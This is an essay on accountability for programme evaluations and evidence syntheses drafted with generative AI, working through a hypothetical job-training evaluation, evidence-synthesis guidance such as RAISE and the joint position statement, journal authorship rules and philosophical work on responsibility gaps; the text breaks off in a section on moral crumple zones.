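# Who answers for evaluations written with AI: human responsibility, checking and meta-evaluation

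## What it means to answer for an evaluation that a machine helped to write

An evaluation is a systematic judgement of the merit or results of a programme, a policy or a body of evidence. Most deal with programmes: Bajraktari (2025), in *Scoping Study on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Climate Change Evaluations*, defines programme evaluation as the systematic assessment of a programme's design, implementation and outcomes. Governments, aid agencies and foundations order such assessments to find out whether something they pay for works, and they usually receive a written report with findings and recommendations. Evidence syntheses, which pool many existing studies to answer one question, do similar work for research. (In computer science "evaluation" often means testing what an AI model can do, which is a different activity.)

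Since late 2022, evaluators have been able to use generative AI, chiefly large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs learn patterns from huge quantities of text and produce new text by predicting what comes next. They can read the documents behind an evaluation, sort the interviews and write the chapters. If a finding turns out to be false, somebody has to answer for it. A model can't meaningfully do so, because nobody can sue it or remove it from a list of approved consultants. The people involved in the evaluation can, but they may not know how the false finding got into the report.

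### Who takes part, and what hangs on the findings

The commissioner is the body that orders an evaluation, pays for it and receives it. The evaluator does the work, either as a member of the commissioner's staff or, very often, as an outside consultant. The people under evaluation are the staff who run the programme and the public it serves. They supply much of the information and have the most to lose from a wrong verdict, but they rarely have much say over the text. The users are the ministers, budget officials and managers who act on the findings, sometimes years later and sometimes after reading only the summary.

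The Australian Treasury's *State of Evaluation in the Australian Government 2026* (2026) counted 847 evaluations being planned, under way or complete in the 41 agencies that supplied figures. Outside providers delivered 52% of them in whole or in part. In a companion survey of 77 agencies, 71% said they used evaluation to inform policy design and decisions, but only 32% routinely published the findings. Both samples are partial, since the Treasury had invited 195 agencies, and those interested in evaluation were presumably more likely to reply. Even so, the survey suggests that an evaluation can influence decisions about a programme while hardly anyone outside the agency can read it.

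### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a regional labour department pays for a twelve-week course that prepares unemployed adults for jobs in warehouses and care homes. About 2,000 people have taken it, and the department must decide whether to fund it for another four years. It hires a consultancy, which assigns three people under a lead evaluator who will sign the report. Under the contract, the course passes if the share of trainees in work six months later is at least ten percentage points higher than the share among similar applicants who did not get a place.

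The team begins by reviewing 200 files: monitoring reports, attendance records, budgets and earlier studies of training schemes. A junior analyst used to spend weeks on these, but can now load them into a model and ask for a summary with references. *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation*, a November 2025 rapid review by Nafizah, Salihu and Jibril for the British research funder UKRI, found that models summarise large documents efficiently and reliably but are much less reliable at synthesising evidence. The review relied on studies of models from 2025 and earlier, so it may understate what current models can do.

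The department could run this step itself. An external evaluator of United Nations programmes recommends this in *AI Is Revolutionizing Everything. Why Do Evaluations Still Look the Same?* (2026), a commentary from ALNAP, a humanitarian learning network. Evaluation offices would have AI synthesise their own files, and the outside team would then look for what the synthesis had missed. That might save money, but it would also make the commissioner an author of some of the evidence used to judge its own programme.

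The next step is to analyse 60 interviews with trainees, instructors and employers. Analysts "code" interviews by attaching a topic label to each statement. *UK Perspectives on Program Evaluations and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Jasper, Wagstaff and Hansrod, 2025) distinguishes deductive coding, in which the analyst picks labels from a fixed list, from inductive coding, in which the analyst devises them while reading. Suppose a trainee says she stopped coming in week four because her sister could no longer mind the children. One analyst would label that "childcare"; another might label it "low commitment", and the report would then attribute a fault in the timetable to the trainee. A model can label all 60 transcripts in minutes. Northwestern University's Program Evaluation Core's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI) Use Policy* lists initial coding among the unit's regular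 uses of generative AI, along with refining survey questions and drafting preliminary summaries.

Synthesis means fitting the different kinds of evidence together. In the invented case, 58% of trainees have work after six months, against 51% of the comparison group, a gain of seven points. Among people who had been out of work for more than a year, the gain is fourteen points. The interviews suggest that parents of small children drop out, and the earlier studies differ in their findings. A model will turn all this into a smooth account on request. *Using AI in Evaluation* (Salihu, Nafizah and Jibril, 2025), which adds interviews with evaluators to the earlier literature review, reports that practice has moved ahead of the published evidence, particularly in qualitative synthesis.

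Somebody must then judge the results. *Decision-making about How and When to use AI in Evaluation* (Melvin, David and colleagues, 2026) summarises the philosopher Michael Scriven's general logic of evaluation as defining criteria, setting standards, measuring, and synthesising the results. Here the criterion is employment, the standard is ten points and the measurement is seven, so the course failed by three points. But it passed comfortably for the people who are hardest to place, and whether that justifies renewal depends on how much weight the department ought to give them. The team cannot calculate that weight from the data. A model told to "write the conclusions" will build some weighting into them, whether or not anyone on the team has thought about it.

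Drafting, the last step, can distort a finding even though it looks like the most harmless step. When an analyst pastes in notes and gets back an executive summary, "a gain of seven points, below the agreed standard" can become "improved employment outcomes". The budget official may read only the summary.

Teams can also decline to use AI. Melvin and her colleagues describe a two-person external team that had four months to devise survey questions for a federally funded centre in the United States and considered using Microsoft 365 Copilot. The evaluators rated the tool against a list of values and turned it down because its low ratings on ethics, equity and environmental stewardship outweighed its good ones. The deliberation added about ten hours, but it meant they could give reasons for their decision. The evaluators believed that without it they would have decided by default on the basis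 of efficiency.

### How many evaluators use these tools

The fullest recent figures come from the *2026 AI Survey* (2026) by the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM), an American society of policy researchers, which gathered 322 responses between 29 April and 20 May 2026. It found that 84% of respondents had used a general-purpose AI assistant for research or policy analysis in the previous twelve months, and about a third used AI tools daily or almost daily. The task ratings in APPAM's *AI Survey Questions and Results* show that about two thirds had tried the tools for literature review or synthesis, 57% for data analysis and 46% for qualitative or text analysis, if everyone who rated the tools for a task is counted, whether or not they found them useful. The questionnaire had no item on drafting reports.

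These respondents are an imperfect sample of evaluators. Only 46% counted applied policy analysis or evaluation among their methods, more than half worked at large research universities, and all of them chose to answer a survey about AI. Surveys of evaluators themselves are very small. Galosy, in *AI in Evaluation Presentation*, found that 62% of 21 respondents used AI tools, and Bajraktari's mid-2024 survey received 32 responses. In a related profession, 79% of the university assessment leaders who answered the *GenAI Survey for Higher Education Assessment Professionals* (2026) said they used AI regularly or occasionally by spring 2026. The UN evaluator in the ALNAP commentary writes that most external evaluators already use AI for desk reviews, coding and drafting, "sometimes for more than they say".

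That last remark is one practitioner's impression, but if people who hide their use from clients also hide it from surveys, all the percentages may be too low. Most evaluators probably now use these tools for something. Nobody has yet measured well what share of finished reports contains a model's analysis, as opposed to its spelling corrections, though that number would be more useful for questions of responsibility.

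### Accountability, answerability, liability and blame

In a 2007 article, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All these parts are necessary. A consultancy that posts its methods on a website has informed the public, but it has not given an account in Bovens's sense unless somebody can question it and act on a bad answer. Bovens required only that consequences be possible, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information.

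In the job-training case, the lead evaluator is an obvious actor and the labour department an obvious forum, because its officials can query the seven points, reject the draft, withhold the final payment or hire someone else next time. The department also answers to the regional parliament for relying on the report, and the junior analyst answers to the lead evaluator. The trainees, whose course may close, have no forum of their own unless the department publishes the report and somebody listens to their objections, so the low rate of routine publication in Australia matters here.

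Evaluators' professional standards use "accountability" more narrowly. Jasper and colleagues take their criteria from the programme evaluation standards of an American joint committee, and in their summary the term means that the approach is transparent and the steps are well documented. Documentation gives a forum something to ask about, but it does not provide the forum or the consequences.

Accountability in Bovens's sense covers several things that people often group together as "responsibility". Answerability means being able and obliged to give reasons for what a report contains. Liability is a legal duty to pay or put things right when the report breaks a contract or causes loss. Blame is a judgement that somebody acted badly. These can fall on different parties. If the analyst ignored an instruction to check the coding, the analyst deserves the blame, the lead evaluator still has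 to explain the result to the department, and the consultancy may owe a refund though its directors did nothing wrong.

A generative model affects liability, blame and answerability to different degrees. Liability hardly changes at first sight, because a contract can bind a firm to deliver accurate work by any method. Blame becomes harder to place, since the error may come from a model's output that a person accepted in good faith. Answerability suffers most, because it requires both the obligation to give reasons and the ability to give them, and a signature secures only the obligation. Jacob (2026), in *Beyond the Hype*, contrasts a model with a spreadsheet, where one can open the cell, read the formula and retrace the error. With a generative model, there is typically no log of decisions that would explain why it produced one version of a summary and not another. The lead evaluator can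 still defend a machine-written finding by going back to the interviews and rebuilding the argument, but this takes much of the time that the model was supposed to save.

### What "humans remain responsible" leaves open

Guidance on AI often amounts to an assurance that humans remain responsible. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (Poudyal, 2026) provides a list for checking how much that assurance settles. It holds that a complete claim of responsibility names an actor, the object or decision at stake, the action required, the standard that applies, the audience to whom the actor owes a justification, and the consequence of failing. The list clearly overlaps with Bovens, and adds what the person must do, to what, and how well.

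Poudyal studied how researchers write about generative AI in higher education, using the titles and abstracts of 366 papers published between November 2022 and August 2026. AI was the most frequent actor in these texts. Under the study's word-matching rules, it was the subject of 447 verbs in the categories studied, most of them verbs of action and none verbs of responsibility. Variants of "responsible AI" appeared 83 times, and "human responsibility" appeared once. Of 166 expressions of duty, 33 did not identify who had the duty, and only two applied to the companies that make the tools.

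The counts come from simple rules, no second coder checked them, and an abstract omits much that the full article may specify. They show a habit of phrasing in a neighbouring field, but they cannot show whether anyone in a given university or consultancy has been assigned the duty. The list does not depend on the counts.

Applied to the job-training report, the sentence doesn't specify whether the analyst, the lead evaluator, the consultancy or the department is responsible. Nor does it specify what they are responsible for, which might be the citations, the interview codes, the recommendation or all of them. It requires no particular action, so a lead evaluator who skimmed the draft and one who reread all 60 transcripts have both complied with it. It sets no standard of accuracy, doesn't identify anyone who could demand an explanation, and includes no consequence for failure.

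A complete version might require the lead evaluator to open every source in the report before submission and confirm that it supports the sentence that cites it. The department's evaluation manager could ask to see the notes of that check, and if a citation failed, the consultancy would have to correct the report at its own expense. These terms cover only citations, so interview coding and the recommendation would each need a separate clause.

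"Humans remain responsible" will sometimes be shorthand for duties that a contract spells out, but the people who write the guidance do not always specify those duties. Nafizah and colleagues recommend that UKRI provide clear accountability structures for AI-supported outputs, in case of unintended errors or harms. They specify who should build these structures, but not who would then answer to whom. Poudyal also points out that a person may have a fully specified duty but lack the means to fulfil it. A lead evaluator with two days for the final check cannot review 300 sources properly, however well the contract is written.

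### Kinds of error, and the evaluation of evaluations

Jacob starts from the view that errors are normal in AI systems because these systems work by probabilities. Some errors are much easier to see than others, so what it would take to answer for them also varies.

The best-known error is the fabricated reference, a citation to a source that does not exist. The job-training report might cite a review of adult training schemes that names plausible authors and a real journal but was never published. Anyone who searches for the review will find that it is missing. A real source that does not support the claim is harder to spot. Suppose the report cites a genuine study as proof that short courses raise employment, but the study was about wage subsidies. A search will confirm that the study exists, so only a reader who opens it will notice the mismatch.

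Checking each sentence of a summary does not reveal evidence that was left out. If the summary of the interviews omits the parents who left because they lacked childcare, every remaining sentence may still be accurate. Jacob describes a summary of an evaluation involving Indigenous communities that seems neutral but leaves out the historical and territorial context needed to understand it. To notice such a gap, a reader has to know the material independently of the summary.

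An unsupported judgement goes beyond the evidence but is worded as if it followed from it. Jacob warns of reports that credit a programme with unproven effects. "The course transformed trainees' prospects" would be an example, since the gain was seven points and the standard was ten. The sources can all be real and the numbers correct, because the fault can lie entirely in the conclusion drawn from them.

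Finally, output can change between runs. Jacob describes two evaluators who give a model the same report and the same prompt and receive summaries that differ in tone, emphasis and even the main messages. This is an illustration rather than an experiment, and two human analysts would also differ, but they can compare their reasons. If the childcare theme appears in one run and not in the next, the team needs to give the labour department a better reason for choosing one version than that it was the one they received.

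Human evaluators made most of these mistakes long before they had language models, and the profession's established remedy is meta-evaluation. Scriven introduced the term in 1969 for judging the quality of an evaluation against stated standards. From 1974 onwards, Daniel Stufflebeam, an American evaluation scholar, developed the idea into a working method with explicit criteria, and argued that evaluators should subject their own work to the kind of scrutiny they apply to others. A meta-evaluator of the job-training report would ask whether the comparison group was fair, whether the interviews support the themes and whether the recommendation follows from the findings. The procedure ranges from a quick rating of the finished text to a new examination of the data, but a rater who sees only the text is unlikely to notice the missing parents.

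### Where the positions part

Some hold that whoever signs the report answers for all of it, including the parts a model wrote, because readers need a specific person to question and only the signatory has offered to be that person. Others reply that commissioners, employers and toolmakers must share the responsibility because they determine the budget, the deadline and the software. Still others would keep certain judgements away from the machine altogether, such as whether a course deserves four more years, however careful the signatory is.

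People can hold more than one of these views, and part of the disagreement is about values, but much of it is about facts. If a competent reviewer with a normal amount of time can find the errors in machine-written analysis, a signature is a promise the signatory can keep; if not, the signatory is closer to an insurer, who pays for failures without being able to prevent them. Other relevant facts are whether evaluators keep a record from which an outsider could reconstruct what the model did, and whether meta-evaluation catches faults that the authors missed. Since accountability in Bovens's sense requires possible consequences, it also matters who has faced consequences when such reports went wrong.

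## The view that whoever signs the report answers for all of it

An evaluation report normally goes out under the name of a person, a team or a firm. On this view, whoever signs it answers for every number, theme and recommendation, whether a colleague, a subcontractor or a language model produced it. In the job-training case, the lead evaluator would have to defend the seven-point gain and the verdict on renewal to the labour department, and could not avoid this by saying that the model wrote that part.

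### The case for a single name

Lead evaluators have long signed for the work of junior analysts, so the rule needs no new institution. Its main attraction is that someone answers for every part of the report. If signatories answered only for what people had written, a consultancy could shrink its responsibility by handing more of the work to a model, and nobody would have to defend the least supervised reports. Under the rule, a firm that automates more takes on more risk, because it vouches for the same text while knowing less about how it was produced.

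Readers also need to know whom to ask. A budget official who doubts the seven points can't tell from the report which steps involved a model or who wrote the prompt, but can find a name on the cover. If responsibility were divided by contribution, someone would first have to work out who did what. The trainees, who already have no forum of their own, would be least able to do that.

It also matters who could have prevented the error. The lead evaluator has the transcripts, knows what the contract requires and can decide not to use a model at all. The company that built the model may know nothing about the course, and the department sees the interviews only if it asks for them. It seems sensible to put the burden on the person who can most easily catch a mistake, since that person then has a reason to look for it. But this only works if the signatory can check the report. Otherwise the threat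 of blame will make signatories anxious, and perhaps deter some people from signing, without improving the reports.

### What the joint statement requires of authors

The fullest version of the view comes from evidence synthesis. Cochrane and JBI (health care), the Campbell Collaboration (social policy) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence all publish systematic reviews, which use explicit, repeatable methods to find and assess all the evidence on a question. In autumn 2025 the four organisations published a joint statement on AI in four journals at once. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) makes authors accountable for the content, methods and findings of a review. This explicitly includes the decision to use AI, how they use it and its effect on the result.

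Because authors' responsibility includes the decision to use AI, an author who chose a faulty tool can't blame the tool. Flemyng and colleagues also hold authors responsible for the social and environmental impacts of their AI use. It is hard to see how a single reviewer could account for a commercial model's energy consumption, so this part of the statement reads more like an aspiration than an enforceable duty.

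Authors must also justify their use of the tool by showing that it is methodologically sound, that it does not undermine the reliability of the review or its conclusions, and that it suits their particular review. A good published accuracy figure isn't enough, because a tool that its makers tested on English-language drug trials may do much worse on studies of adult training schemes, half of them government reports in other languages. The closer the test material is to the author's own, the more the author can rely on the result. Authors who are still unsure may have to pilot the tool in their own review, and the statement concedes that the time and skill this takes may outweigh the gain.

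Authors are supposed to settle all this in the protocol, the plan they write before the review begins. They should consider who will use the review, how much error those users could tolerate and what could reduce the risk. The burden of proof is on the author throughout, so nobody else has to show that the tool did harm.

The statement acknowledges that people working alone make mistakes. In rapid reviews, one person often reads the abstracts and decides which studies to keep. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that a lone screener wrongly excludes 13% of the relevant studies, and they suggest that AI could act as a second reader. If authors answer for the effects of their choices, it seems that an author who turns down a good tool should answer for the studies that a lone screener then misses. The statement does not include this responsibility, and most discussion of signatories' duties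 covers only the risks of using AI.

Poudyal's list of what a complete claim of responsibility contains is a useful test of the statement, which names the actor, the object and most of the required actions. The audience is reasonably clear too, since authors must report in the manuscript any AI use that makes or suggests judgements. Cochrane's *Author Digest, March 2026* (2026) told authors that a section disclosing AI use would be mandatory for every type of review from May. But the statement includes no consequence for an author who fails to meet its requirements, although the journals can presumably still reject or retract papers.

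The standard is the weakest element. Cochrane's *Setting the standards for responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* quotes Ella Flemyng, who leads its work on research integrity, calling the statement "a clear, shared standard". It is shared, but a few months earlier Cochrane had told authors that there was no consensus on how correct an AI-assisted review should be, and had pointed out that human reviewers also err through inexperience and fatigue. Authors must therefore show that their review is still rigorous, with no agreed measure of how much error is too much.

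### How the recommendations behind it have changed

The statement is based on a set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). Flemyng and colleagues disclose in their declarations of interest that nine of the statement's thirteen authors also wrote RAISE. The four organisations' endorsement is evidence that RAISE has influential backers, but it isn't an independent assessment.

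RAISE has changed since the statement came out. Thomas and Hair report in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that it was first published as a single paper in September 2024, then as three papers in summer 2025, which the group has since updated twice and submitted to a journal. The statement drew on version 2.1, which was still in development, and told authors always to follow the latest version. Cochrane now refers authors to "RAISE 2026", which includes new guidance from March 2026, and still treats the joint statement as its position. The first duty on the list, to "remain ultimately responsible" for the synthesis, has not changed. Thomas and Hair want RAISE to spread further, and in April 2026 they presented it to a committee of the US National Academies that is updating American standards for systematic reviews.

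The 2026 guidance is more specific about how much checking each use of AI requires. Authors may use some outputs directly if they account for known limitations. A person must verify others, typically by reading the whole output and correcting it where necessary. For a third group, authors must validate the tool by testing it on the review's own material, and rely on it only if it performs adequately, for instance about as well as people do. A fourth group is fit only for exploring ideas or supplementing an established method, and authors should not rely on the rest at all.

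The meaning of a signature depends a good deal on the difference between verification and validation. Thomas and Hair put text drafting under verification, and screening, data extraction and quality assessment under validation. An author can therefore answer for a whole review of 5,000 abstracts without having read them all. The author answers for having tested the tool properly and for deciding that the result was good enough, much as a chemist answers for a reading from a balance she has calibrated.

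RAISE also has a checklist for deciding whether to hand a task to a tool. *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, goes through its five headings: the tool's purpose, the data behind it, its tested performance, the team's ability to use it, and its licences and documentation. To explain why the data matter, they describe two medical students. Kai scored 95% in the final exam after seeing a leaked copy, while Ren scored 68% without one. Like Kai's score, a tool's test results are unreliable if its developers tested it on the same material they trained it on, so the author has to find out whether they did.

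The author then decides whether to proceed, proceed with safeguards, or not proceed. Flemyng and Lenkewitz suggest considering not proceeding if nobody but the developer has validated the tool, if its outputs cannot be audited, or if the developer does not respond to questions. RAISE separately asks toolmakers to publish how their tools work. On the signatory view, missing information is a reason for the author not to use the tool, and an author who uses it anyway answers for the risk. This position is consistent, but it may leave authors with very few tools they can honestly justify using.

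Flemyng and Lenkewitz note that there is still no consensus on what level of performance is good enough. Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and has begun testing them in real reviews. It expected results in the latter part of 2026. Those results could show authors how the tools perform in practice, but someone will still have to decide how many missed studies are acceptable.

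### Checking without a named person, and a rule that names one

The United Nations has a looser rule for programme evaluations. *Ethical Principles for Harnessing AI in United Nations Evaluations* (2025) calls for people to validate and oversee what AI produces, but it does not name a person who answers for the result. The UN Evaluation Group (UNEG), a network of the UN bodies' evaluation offices, approved the principles as a reference document at its annual meeting that year.

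Accountability for a piece of work continues after the activity of overseeing it has ended. A junior officer might validate a summary in March and have left the agency by September, when a government disputes it. UN CEB's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which apply across the UN system, list "human autonomy and oversight" separately from "responsibility and accountability". When an outside consultant writes an evaluation and an agency's evaluation office publishes it, each could believe that the other had validated the AI's part. Supporters of the signatory view would say that naming one responsible person closes this gap. However, a network whose members hire evaluators in different ways may be unable to pick one role that fits them all, and each agency can still name someone in its contracts.

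The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research papers, requires evaluators to stand by all the content and language in their report as their own judgement. Under its policy, *AI/LLM use in evaluations*, they must also independently verify any point that an AI tool raises and put in at least eight hours of human work on top of the time the tool takes. The policy limits what they may use AI for, and The Unjournal describes the rules as still evolving.

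Extending the duty to language is a good idea, since wording can mislead even when every fact is right. Under this rule, the lead evaluator in the job-training case could not disown the sentence that the course "transformed trainees' prospects" as the model's flourish. The eight-hour minimum is more debatable, because it measures effort but can't show that the effort went to the right places. Still, it gives an honest evaluator a reason to refuse a two-hour job, and most guidance in this area contains no numbers.

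### Why a model cannot be an author

Academic journals have applied a version of the signatory rule for longer than evaluators have, and this rule explains why they do not accept a model as an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI in January 2026. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells authors not to list AI as an author and makes humans ultimately responsible for the accuracy of anything they generate with it. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* already said that members of a large author group should approve the final manuscript, be able to take public responsibility for the work and have full confidence in the accuracy of what the others did.

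None of this depends on how good the model's work is. In *Generative AI in Publishing*, Yan, Glickman and colleagues (2026) give an edited account of a discussion of this point among journal editors at a statistics conference on 2 August 2026. Lan Wang, a former co-editor of the *Annals of Statistics*, distinguished making an intellectual contribution from being able to approve a submission and accept responsibility for it. A model may make a very good intellectual contribution and still fail to qualify.

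The editors judged acceptable use by whether the named authors understood the work, had verified it, had made an identifiable intellectual contribution and could answer for every claim, rather than by how much text or code a model had produced. Paul Albert, who co-edits *Statistics in Medicine*, compared AI to a research assistant whose output the researcher must understand. He had seen postdoctoral researchers bring back plausible material from a model and then fail to explain it when questioned, though any of them could still have signed a paper.

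An audience member proposed that authors defend their papers in public discussion. Albert and Yulin Hswen, an editor at the medical journal *JAMA*, found this promising, but Mark Glickman, who chaired the session, worried that it would penalise less confident speakers. A commissioner could easily do something similar. The labour department could ask the lead evaluator in a meeting why the report gives childcare more weight than low pay. An evaluator who had only skimmed the draft would probably struggle within a few minutes. Someone who was well prepared but nervous could answer in writing instead.

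Another questioner asked who should get the credit if a powerful system produces correct and creative research but can't be a co-author. Wang and a fellow editor, Minge Xie, acknowledged that AI may eventually supply a major share of an intellectual product, which current authorship rules can't accommodate. Yan and colleagues report that the panel did not resolve who gets credit, owns the work or is liable when the human contribution is comparatively small.

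This is awkward for the signatory view because authorship has traditionally combined credit with risk. People accept responsibility for a paper partly because it is theirs. If a model did nearly all the work, the signatory is closer to a guarantor, like a company director who signs accounts that other people compiled. That role is coherent, and commissioners may be happy with it, but a mere guarantor would fail the editors' test, which requires an identifiable intellectual contribution. Journals therefore require authors to contribute intellectually as well as take responsibility, and evaluation bodies that borrow their wording should decide whether they want both.

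The panel article is a small example of the practice. Its authors disclose that they used OpenAI's Codex to help organise, draft and revise it, that they checked attributed remarks against the transcript, and that they retain responsibility for accuracy and interpretation. Readers learn much more from the mention of the check than from the acceptance of responsibility. The check gives them some reason to trust that Albert made the remarks above, but rather less reason to trust how the article groups those remarks into themes, because the authors specify no comparable check for that.

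### One person to question instead of two

The most interesting objection to the signatory view comes from a column in Hong Kong's *The Standard* by Ng and Ng, a retired chief executive and his son. They write that professional work has traditionally involved a preparer, who produces it, and a reviewer, who examines it. The reviewer can ask how a figure came about, which evidence supports it and why the preparer made a particular judgement. Each answers for a different part of the work. If a model prepares the work instead, the workflow diagram looks almost the same, but only one accountable person remains.

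Ng and Ng point out that when a reviewer questions the model, the reply is just more generated output, which may describe a plausible route to the result without being a verifiable record of the route taken. They compare the reviewer to a chef who must approve a finished dish. A chef with a good palate can judge the taste, but can't establish by tasting where the ingredients came from or what somebody substituted.

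In the job-training case, suppose the lead evaluator asks the junior analyst why a trainee who left in week four has the label "low commitment". The analyst might cite a passage in the transcript, or might admit to coding the last ten interviews late on a Friday. The admission is more useful, because the lead evaluator then knows which other transcripts to reopen. If a model had coded the interviews, the lead evaluator couldn't get that kind of admission. The analyst also has a reputation to protect, and so has a reason to be careful before any review. When a model does the coding, nearly all the care has to come during the review.

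The contrast is less stark than the column suggests, because human preparers also forget their reasons and invent tidy ones afterwards. A team can also bring back a second person by having the junior analyst run the model and answer for its labels. This helps if the analyst reads the transcripts and corrects the labels, and so can answer the lead evaluator's questions, but not if the analyst simply forwards the file. A second model cannot take the analyst's place. According to Yan and colleagues, the editors agreed that confirmation by another automated system does not prove correctness, and Albert suspected that an AI checker might reproduce the original error.

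Defenders of the signatory view can accept most of this and still keep their rule. If only one accountable person is left, that person has to do more. Ng and Ng themselves conclude that the human must examine the evidence, the assumptions and the path to the answer closely enough to make the judgement their own. The Unjournal's rule requires much the same. This duty is much larger than the one lead evaluators used to accept when they signed for an analyst's work, because the reviewer now has to do part of the preparer's job as well.

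### What the larger duty involves

The job-training report allows a rough estimate of the work. The hours below are guesses, and a different team might halve or double them.

The employment figures are the easiest part to check. The lead evaluator might need half a day to recalculate the 58% and the 51% from the data and check that applicants who missed a place are a fair comparison for those who got one. If the more motivated applicants got the places, some of the seven-point difference may reflect motivation rather than the course. Suppose the report also makes 80 claims from the 200 background files. Spending five minutes reading each cited passage in context would take nearly seven hours. This would show whether the sources support the claims, but not what the model had left out.

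The interviews take longer. Reading all 60 transcripts at forty minutes each would take forty hours, so the lead evaluator will want to read a sample. Suppose six of the 60 interviewees are parents who left because of childcare, and the model's summary omits them. If she picks ten transcripts at random, there is about a 32% chance that none of the six will be among them. With twenty transcripts, the chance falls to about 8%, but the reading takes about thirteen hours. Even then, she may find only one or two of these parents, and she must notice that they matter.

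She could instead treat the coding as RAISE treats data extraction. She and the analyst would label twenty transcripts without seeing the model's labels, compare the results, and rely on the model for the other forty if it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. She could then answer for the procedure. But if a trainee objected to the label "low commitment", agreement on twenty other transcripts would not justify that label, and she would have to read that trainee's interview and decide for herself. Making the judgement one's own seems to require at least this much wherever an individual label affects the verdict.

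The recommendation depends on how much weight to give the people who had been out of work longest, and neither sampling nor validation helps with that. The lead evaluator would need to decide on that weight and write down her reasons, preferably before reading the model's draft, because it is hard to tell afterwards whether she agrees with a fluent argument or has merely failed to object to it. She would also have to compare the executive summary with the findings line by line, in case the summary omits "below the agreed standard".

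Including the twenty-transcript sample, the checking takes about three working days before she starts on the recommendation or the summary. A consultancy that based its price on the time AI would save may have allowed one day for checking.

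## The view that organisations and toolmakers must share the responsibility

Suppose the lead evaluator in the job-training case signs after one day of checking instead of three, and a reader discovers that the report left out the parents who quit for lack of childcare. On the signatory view, she answers for the omission. But a director at the consultancy set the budget, the labour department set the deadline, and a company she has never dealt with built the model. Many writers on technology and accountability would say that her signature mainly identifies someone to blame. They want the people who set those conditions to answer for them.

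### Responsibility without control

The best-known philosophical argument for this view is in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which begins with the principle that it is just to hold people responsible only for what they could control. In Matthias's account, people have control if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among real alternatives.

With an ordinary machine, responsibility depends on the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual can predict the result and is responsible for it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias applies this even to candles, whose "manual" is common knowledge. A man who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

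Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that learns. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that keep adapting to the traffic and leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses an important meeting, and somebody loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building chose it. Matthias concludes that for some machine behaviour, no one has enough control to be justly held responsible. He calls this the responsibility gap, and thinks society will have to deal with it because giving up such machines isn't realistic.

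Matthias's argument fits language models only in part. His hardest cases are machines that go on learning while people use them, whereas the model that codes the 60 interviews normally stays the same throughout. But it is a neural network, and he points out that people can find out what a network has learned only by testing it and watching what it does. The lead evaluator therefore could not learn from a manual which themes the model will find.

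Matthias also considers having an expert verify the machine's output, but dismisses the idea in a footnote. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. If every such machine could have an expert beside it, he writes, nobody would need the machine. This argument is much less convincing for evaluation. The lead evaluator is available and could read all 60 transcripts, but her time costs money. Matthias counts economic reasons among those that make supervision impossible, but "impossible" seems the wrong word when somebody decided not to pay for it. The department can find out who made that decision and ask for the reasons.

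This is close to the main reply to Matthias, which is that the responsibility gap is overstated because someone always chose to use the tool. On this view, a machine has no standing to act for itself, and the people who put it to work for their own purposes accepted responsibility for the results when they did so. A farmer who burns stubble on a windy day is responsible for any hedge that catches fire, even though she can't predict which one will. Matthias partly anticipates this reply. He grants that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling lifts without advertising their dangers, but he treats that as a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safer kind of lift to choose.

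How far the reply succeeds depends on whether knowing how often a tool fails is enough to make someone responsible for its errors. Matthias thinks it isn't. Even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, he says, that is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. The RAISE guidance on evidence synthesis assumes the opposite, since it lets authors answer for a tool's output after testing the tool on a sample. I think most people would side with RAISE, because surgeons and engineers routinely answer for known risks. But Matthias is right that the 97% figure doesn't explain why this executive missed this meeting. Whoever chose the tool can answer for taking the risk, but may still be unable to explain why it gave a particular trainee a particular label.

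The reply also supports the signatory view less than it appears to. If the consultancy's director bought the licences and priced the bid assuming the team would use them, the director chose the tool, and the lead evaluator chose only whether to object.

### Many hands and the nearest person

Often several people made choices that mattered. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability in computing, which Elish (2019) takes up in *Moral Crumple Zones*: the problem of many hands, bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and the ownership of software without liability for it. The problem of many hands is that when many people contribute to a result, it is hard to say which of them is responsible. Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. So many programmers and executives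 had worked on it that their number obscured the responsibility of the key individuals.

The parents could have gone missing from the report in a similar way. Suppose the analyst's prompt asked for the "main reasons" for leaving, the model left out a reason that came up in only six of 60 interviews, the software built around the model displayed only the five most common themes, and the lead evaluator had one day for checking. Each of these is defensible on its own, but together they remove from the report the people whose problem the department could most easily fix.

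Elish finds that the blame in such cases tends to go to the nearest human operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the relevant water level. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed human error, although the plant's managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running.

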